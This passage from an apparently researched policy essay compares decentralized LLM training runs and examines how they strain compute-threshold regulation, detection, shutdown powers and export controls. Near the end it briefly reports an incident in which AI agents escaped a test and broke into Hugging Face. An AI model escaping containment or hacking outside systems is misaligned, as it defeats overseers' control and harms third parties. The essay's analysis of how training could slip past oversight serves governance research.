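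| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Hardware | Links | Weights released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCoX | 107 billion | 14–142 million (estimate) | 9 × 10¹⁸ to 9 × 10¹⁹ (estimate) | 160 A800s | 1 Gbps, emulated | No |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Contributors' machines | Internet | Yes |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 8 B200s per peer | Internet | Yes |
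| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 A100s | Median 0.86 Gbps up, 1.3 Gbps down | None announced |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | Not announced | Not announced | Sites in four US regions | 2–5 Gbps | None announced |

Orion-100B is the closest match to DiLoCoX in size and design. In *Orion-100B*, Steffen Cruz describes a 16-stage pipeline with three replicas, for a total of 48 chips. Each stage ran on a separate machine, so its output had to cross the internet to reach the next stage, whereas Qi and colleagues report no limit on traffic between stages in DiLoCoX. To make the slower links workable, Macrocosmos altered the model to cut the data each stage passes on by a factor of 64, from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2.

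Orion-100B processed about 9,000 tokens per second while training, or 188 per chip. DiLoCoX processed 23 per chip, on chips with the same peak speed. The gap may be somewhat smaller, because 1.1 billion tokens over the 28 training phases that Cruz plots, at 100 minutes each, is about 6,500 tokens per second. Even at that rate, Orion-100B was nearly six times as fast per chip, which is further evidence that the slow link was not DiLoCoX's main problem.

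Cruz puts Orion-100B's speed during the training phases at roughly 65% of what the same chips would reach if they were side by side and connected by fast links. The DiLoCoX paper does not make this comparison.

Orion-100B does not confirm that DiLoCoX works. Macrocosmos used about 10 local steps where Qi and colleagues started with 125, did not compress the pseudo-gradients and did not apply updates a round late. It stopped the run after about two days because of cost, when the model had trained on only one token for every 91 parameters. Cruz calls the run a demonstration that the system is viable, not a complete training run. At the lowest rental price Cruz quotes, $1.25 per chip-hour, those two days would have cost about $3,000.

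### Uneven links and lost machines

An emulated network usually gives every machine the same steady connection. In the Orion run, several machines occasionally took much longer than the rest to upload their weights, which left other chips idle. Each stage held about a sixteenth of the model, or 25 GB at full precision, which takes about four minutes to send at the median upload speed. The upload and merging phases together took 22 minutes on average. Slow machines explain only part of the extra time, because merging needs more than one transfer. Still, a test with identical links would not have shown their effect.

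The other runs also stopped training to exchange data. INTELLECT-1's contributors trained for about 38 minutes and then synchronized for 7, according to Epoch AI. BlockEden.xyz's *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports that each round for the larger model had about 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time.

DiLoCoX overlaps the exchange of updates with training. Doing this for Covenant-72B would have made the run at most 6% faster, so even a small loss of quality from late updates might not have been worth it. Qi and colleagues also decided against sending only the largest entries of an update. SparseLoCo does this within small chunks of the update, then rounds the values to two bits, and Covenant-72B shows that the approach can train a large model from scratch.

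Machines also fail during long runs. If DiLoCoX ran as two pipelines of 80 chips, as the memory figures suggest, one broken chip would stop half of the training, and the other half would soon wait for the missing update. Macrocosmos handled this by letting data take different routes through the network, so work could continue when one machine dropped out.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a system that divides the chips into groups that train without waiting for one another. The researchers deliberately caused failures, including the loss of whole groups. The remaining groups kept training, and the lost ones rejoined when they came back online. In simulations with frequent failures, the system spent 88% of its time on useful training, compared with 27% for standard training.

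The 12-billion-parameter run used real links between regions and trained more than 20 times as fast as it would have with conventional synchronization. Like DiLoCoX's 357-fold speedup, this figure depends on a very slow baseline. The links were two to five times as fast as the one Qi and colleagues emulated, and the model was a ninth of the size.

### Participants nobody has vetted

When anyone can join a training run, some participants may send useless or harmful updates, a problem that limiting connection speeds in a test can't reproduce. In June 2025, Macrocosmos opened the training of a 15-billion-parameter model to the public. Cruz writes that the system "fell over almost immediately" because of overload and attacks. The company spent the following months on a model a tenth of that size, and for Orion-100B it rented all the machines itself. It still lists training with untrusted participants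 at that scale as future work.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a run that went further by letting peers join and leave partway through without permission, while Gauntlet validated and rewarded their contributions. Hugging Face's *Covenant-72B* model card reports more than 20 participants, whereas 0G reports more than 70 contributors. The two sources may be using different counts, such as peers active at one time and everyone who ever took part.

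Even so, few people could have joined, because every peer had to hold the whole model, which took eight Nvidia B200 chips at about $50 per hour by Cruz's estimate. Cruz, whose company offers a competing system, calls this permissionless in protocol but not in participation. A participant in a system like Orion's could contribute a single A100 for $1.25 per hour. These prices show what it costs to join, but not which system trains a model for less, because eight B200s do far more work per hour than one A100.

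0G proposes a different safeguard, trusted execution environments. These are sealed areas of a processor that can certify which program ran on which data. They could expose a participant who skips work or alters the program, but they can't verify that the data was good. 0G says it is using them in the retraining. The DiLoCoX experiment did not test this safeguard because it had no untrusted participants.

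### A model that people can use

Benchmarks on a finished model can reveal problems that a short run's training loss does not. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B were both trained on about a trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 is about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model released around the same time and trained with a similar amount of compute. That suggests training over slow links wasted little compute, but it also shows that a large parameter count is a poor measure of ability.

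Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and beat Meta's Llama 2 70B, a conventionally trained model from 2023. Its developers also made a chat version. Newer models score much higher. In a table that 0G Labs published with 0GM-1.0, Covenant-72B scored 42% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, while a Qwen 3.6 model with half as many parameters scored 76%.

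Google DeepMind made the cleanest comparison of quality by training Gemma 4 models with both Decoupled DiLoCo and standard methods. The models averaged 64.1% and 64.4%, respectively, across a set of benchmarks. Qi and colleagues compared only training losses, and DiLoCoX's final loss was 7.7% higher than that of standard training.

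## What decentralized training means for compute governance

Governments have begun to regulate AI through computing power, or compute, because training advanced models takes so much of it. Methods like DiLoCoX could weaken these rules by letting a developer spread a training run over many smaller sites. The 107-billion-parameter run was far too small to trigger any of these rules.

### Compute as a basis for law

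Supporters of compute governance describe compute as detectable, quantifiable, excludable and concentrated. It is detectable because a large data center uses too much power to hide. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) put the demand of the largest training runs at well over 100 megawatts, roughly what 80,000 households use. Compute is quantifiable because an auditor can calculate it from the operator's records by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed in use and the seconds they run (*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026). It is excludable because a government can block a sale of chips, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. It is concentrated because only a few companies make advanced chips or own them in large numbers.

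Lawmakers have set compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which legal duties apply. As Rahman summarizes them, the EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations and adversarial testing for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 imposes transparency and incident-reporting rules on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with penalties of up to $1 million.

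According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), most of SB 53's duties apply only if the developer also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The law's compute total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as pre-training.

Neither number appears to have changed in 2026. A change in California would probably require a new law because, according to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust the bill's scope by regulation. Instead, the state's technology department must review the definitions every year and may recommend updates, according to the National Law Review. New York and Illinois now also have laws on the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

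### DiLoCoX on the legal scale

At six operations per parameter for each token, training the DiLoCoX model on ten passes over WikiText-103 (1.03 billion tokens) would have taken:

6 × (107 × 10⁹) × (1.03 × 10⁹) ≈ 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is some 15,000 times below the EU threshold. The real run was probably smaller still.

| Run or threshold | FLOP | Compared with the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DiLoCoX (estimate) | 9 × 10¹⁸ to 9 × 10¹⁹ | 110,000 to 1.1 million times lower |
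| Same model, ten passes over WikiText-103 | 7 × 10²⁰ | 15,000 times lower |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 21 times lower |
| Same model as DiLoCoX, 20 tokens per parameter | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 7 times lower |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 10 times higher |

At the speed the team reported, its 160 chips would need about 130 years to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A full training run of the kind 0G has promised would stay below that threshold at 20 tokens per parameter, but it would exceed the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 for an international agreement. Crossing the EU threshold would take about 15.6 trillion tokens, slightly more than the 14.8 trillion that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, according to Epoch AI.

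### Whether a threshold applies

Splitting a training run over several sites does not bring it below a legal compute threshold. Both laws count all the compute that goes into a model, wherever the chips are, so a model trained at ten sites that each contribute 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is well above California's threshold.

Decentralized training makes it harder to identify the developer. SB 53 applies to any person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, according to the National Law Review's summary. A company that coordinates outside contributors, as Covenant AI did for Covenant-72B, would seem to fit this description. If a network has no coordinator, the law's duties might fall on every contributor or on none.

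SB 53's revenue test probably matters more in practice than its compute threshold. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the best-known start-ups in decentralized training had raised a total of about $145 million. Most of the law's duties would not apply to companies of that size, even if they trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP.

A limit on the compute one customer may use at one data center is easier to avoid than a limit on the compute used to train the whole model. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made data centers check the identity of customers who used enough compute to train a covered model. Soon after the veto, the policy writer Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, pointed out in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that a customer could avoid such checks by dividing a training run among several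 data centers.

### Whether regulators can see the run

Kryś and colleagues call this practice compute structuring. They think methods like DiLoCo make it much more feasible, but they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. Cloud providers could look for it in their customers' network traffic, but they would have to share information because each provider sees only its own part of the run. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* makes the same point about audits of billing records and usage logs, which the US could use to enforce limits on the compute that foreign customers rent.

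Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, think the danger is overstated. In Transformer's 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they explained that only about a dozen companies own data centers that could supply a frontier training run, even across several sites. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts of compute. The article adds that a secret network of data centers would need so much fiber-optic construction that people would notice.

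Low-communication training weakens the point about fiber. DiLoCoX probably lost little speed to its slow link, and Covenant-72B's contributors used ordinary internet connections. The point about ownership still holds, because a developer would need about 85,000 A800 chips to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in three months at DiLoCoX's efficiency, compared with about 8,000 in a well-run data center.

The concern is about developers who want to hide, since open projects are easy to find. Covenant AI, for example, recruited contributors in public and released the model, so a regulator could have followed the run by reading the announcements.

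Rahman modeled such a developer and concluded that, with enough money, it could train above the current thresholds without a large data center, though less and less efficiently. Rahman's proposed remedies include registries of chips and computing clusters, forensic accounting, whistleblower programs and physical inspections. Being able to train over slower links would not help a developer get around most of these, because it would still have to obtain the chips, and a project that size needs staff who know about it.

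*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic, warning that frontier training could become physically hard to detect within a decade. It also discusses Mueller's objection that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computing infrastructure in general. This would be a strong objection to policing all computing, but it is a weaker one to thresholds, which concern only a few very large runs on chips that few companies own.

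### Whether anyone can stop it

The DiLoCoX experiment ran on machines that one team controlled and could have switched off. Kryś and colleagues worry about networks whose participants coordinate directly with one another. If some machines drop out, the rest reorganize and carry on, so a government has no obvious person or place to send an order to. When they wrote in 2025, no training network was fully decentralized, although several developers were aiming for that.

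They consider this a bigger problem than releasing a finished model's weights. Nobody can recall published weights, but running a large model for many users still takes specialized chips, usually in data centers where a government can intervene. A peer-to-peer network could remove that chance to intervene too.

In November 2026 California's government proposed a power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous system. According to the press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would also need verified procedures for shutting down their models. These measures could work for distributed training, where one company controls every site. They would work for a run like Covenant-72B only if the coordinating company could make the contributors stop.

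Alexander Long, founder of the start-up Pluralis Research, called this the "No-Off Problem" in a 2024 paper. Long still argued that open, shared training lowers the overall risk, because outsiders can see how a model develops and no single company controls it. Kryś and colleagues also see benefits in spreading power more widely and in letting people contribute private data without handing it to a central company.

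Openness makes a training run easier to detect but gives no one a way to stop it. It also depends on the organizers' good faith, and 0G does not appear to have published the checkpoints it promised.

How much decentralized training matters for compute governance depends on how powerful the models it produces are. Kryś and colleagues expect decentralized networks to help more groups obtain powerful models, especially if companies that now publish their models' weights stop doing so. But they think governments may not need to intervene if these networks stay far behind the leading companies and defenses against misuse improve in the meantime.

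### How soon decentralized runs could reach the thresholds

Epoch AI expects the largest decentralized training runs to use less compute than the largest frontier runs for the rest of this decade. In December 2025, it estimated that they had used about a thousandth as much. Compute had been growing about 20-fold a year for decentralized runs and about 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

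Epoch AI is fairly optimistic about the engineering but doubts that these projects can gather enough chips. It uses Folding@home, a volunteer computing project for biology, as a guide. At its peak, that network had enough raw speed to perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, similar to the training compute of GPT-4. A network with as much hardware, by value, as Bitcoin's could perform 3 × 10²⁷. Model quality also falls as the number of participants rises. By a rough extrapolation, a run with 10,000 nodes would need six times as much compute as a centralized run to produce an equally good model.

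The legal thresholds, however, stay fixed as frontier models use more compute. Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026, used about a twentieth of the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If decentralized runs kept growing 20-fold a year, one would reach that threshold in spring 2027 and 10²⁶ FLOP around the end of that year. Growth that fast may well not last, but decentralized training could still cross the EU threshold years before it produces models that rival the best. A decentralized model would probably also be weaker than a centralized one trained with the same compute, so it would reach a threshold at a lower level of ability.

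Epoch AI infers that decentralized projects limit how far governments can regulate AI through large data centers. Rules enforced only at those data centers would not cover any model small enough for a decentralized network to train. Regulators can't rely on the weakness of these networks for long, because algorithms and chips keep improving.

### Why export controls still matter

Training over slow links reduces the need for fast networks between sites, but not the number of calculations. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls on chips to remain useful. They also expect the largest companies to stay ahead, since those companies can adopt any improvement in decentralized training and already have far more chips.

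DiLoCoX ran on Nvidia's A800, a chip designed to comply with a US export rule. In October 2022, the US restricted sales to China of chips that combined high computing speed with fast links to other chips. The A800 computes as fast as the restricted A100 but exchanges data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link-speed test. Its new measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value. For the A800 this gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800, so exporting it to China then required a license. Nvidia had been free to sell the chip there for about a year before that, so Qi and colleagues' use of it does not suggest that anyone broke the rules.

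Low-communication training supports the decision to focus on computing speed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning by Ramiah and colleagues that networking restrictions are of "increasingly questionable" use against distributed training. But DiLoCoX still needs fast links among the dozens of chips that hold each copy of the model. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export rules could cover chips' memory speed and the networking equipment inside a machine. Nothing in DiLoCoX's design suggests such controls would fail.

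### Efficient models and company accounts

Most of Ball's case against thresholds does not depend on decentralized training. As chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold applies to more small developers. If lawmakers raise the threshold to spare those developers, it won't cover models that achieve the same abilities with less compute. Ball noted that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on important benchmarks 18 months after its release. He was much less sure about decentralized training, writing that it might never work across data centers with different owners.

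Later evidence supports Ball's argument about efficiency. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Some used far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research.

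backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, reported that the figure includes training after pre-training. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. SB 53 could therefore still cover Anthropic, which would need only one model above the threshold to count as a frontier developer. Still, the statement shows that the threshold separates dangerous models from harmless ones less well than lawmakers had assumed.

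That gap may already have had consequences. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. State officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). McCandlish blamed reliance on the compute threshold and wants regulators to also consider a model's abilities and the pace of AI-assisted research. Anthropic has recommended since June that lawmakers lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers.

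Other proposals cover everything a company does with its chips, not just one training run. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) suggests that AI companies regularly report how much compute they use for developing more capable AI, for safety research and for serving customers. Outside auditors would check that the company uses its known chips as reported and that it has no others. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that almost any limit on AI development needs both checks, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on hidden chips.

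Companies probably already have most of the necessary records. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) rates the feasibility of a similar measure as moderate to high, since developers track compute closely to control costs. Deciding which category each job belongs to is harder. A California bill introduced on 7 December 2026 would require leading developers to submit independently verified reports of this kind every month. The bill would also cap the share of compute that companies devote to AI systems that build more capable successors, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

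Auditing a company's accounts works well even when its training is distributed, because a company with ten data centers still has one set of books. A network of independent contributors has no common accounts to audit, so regulators would still need to know where the chips are.
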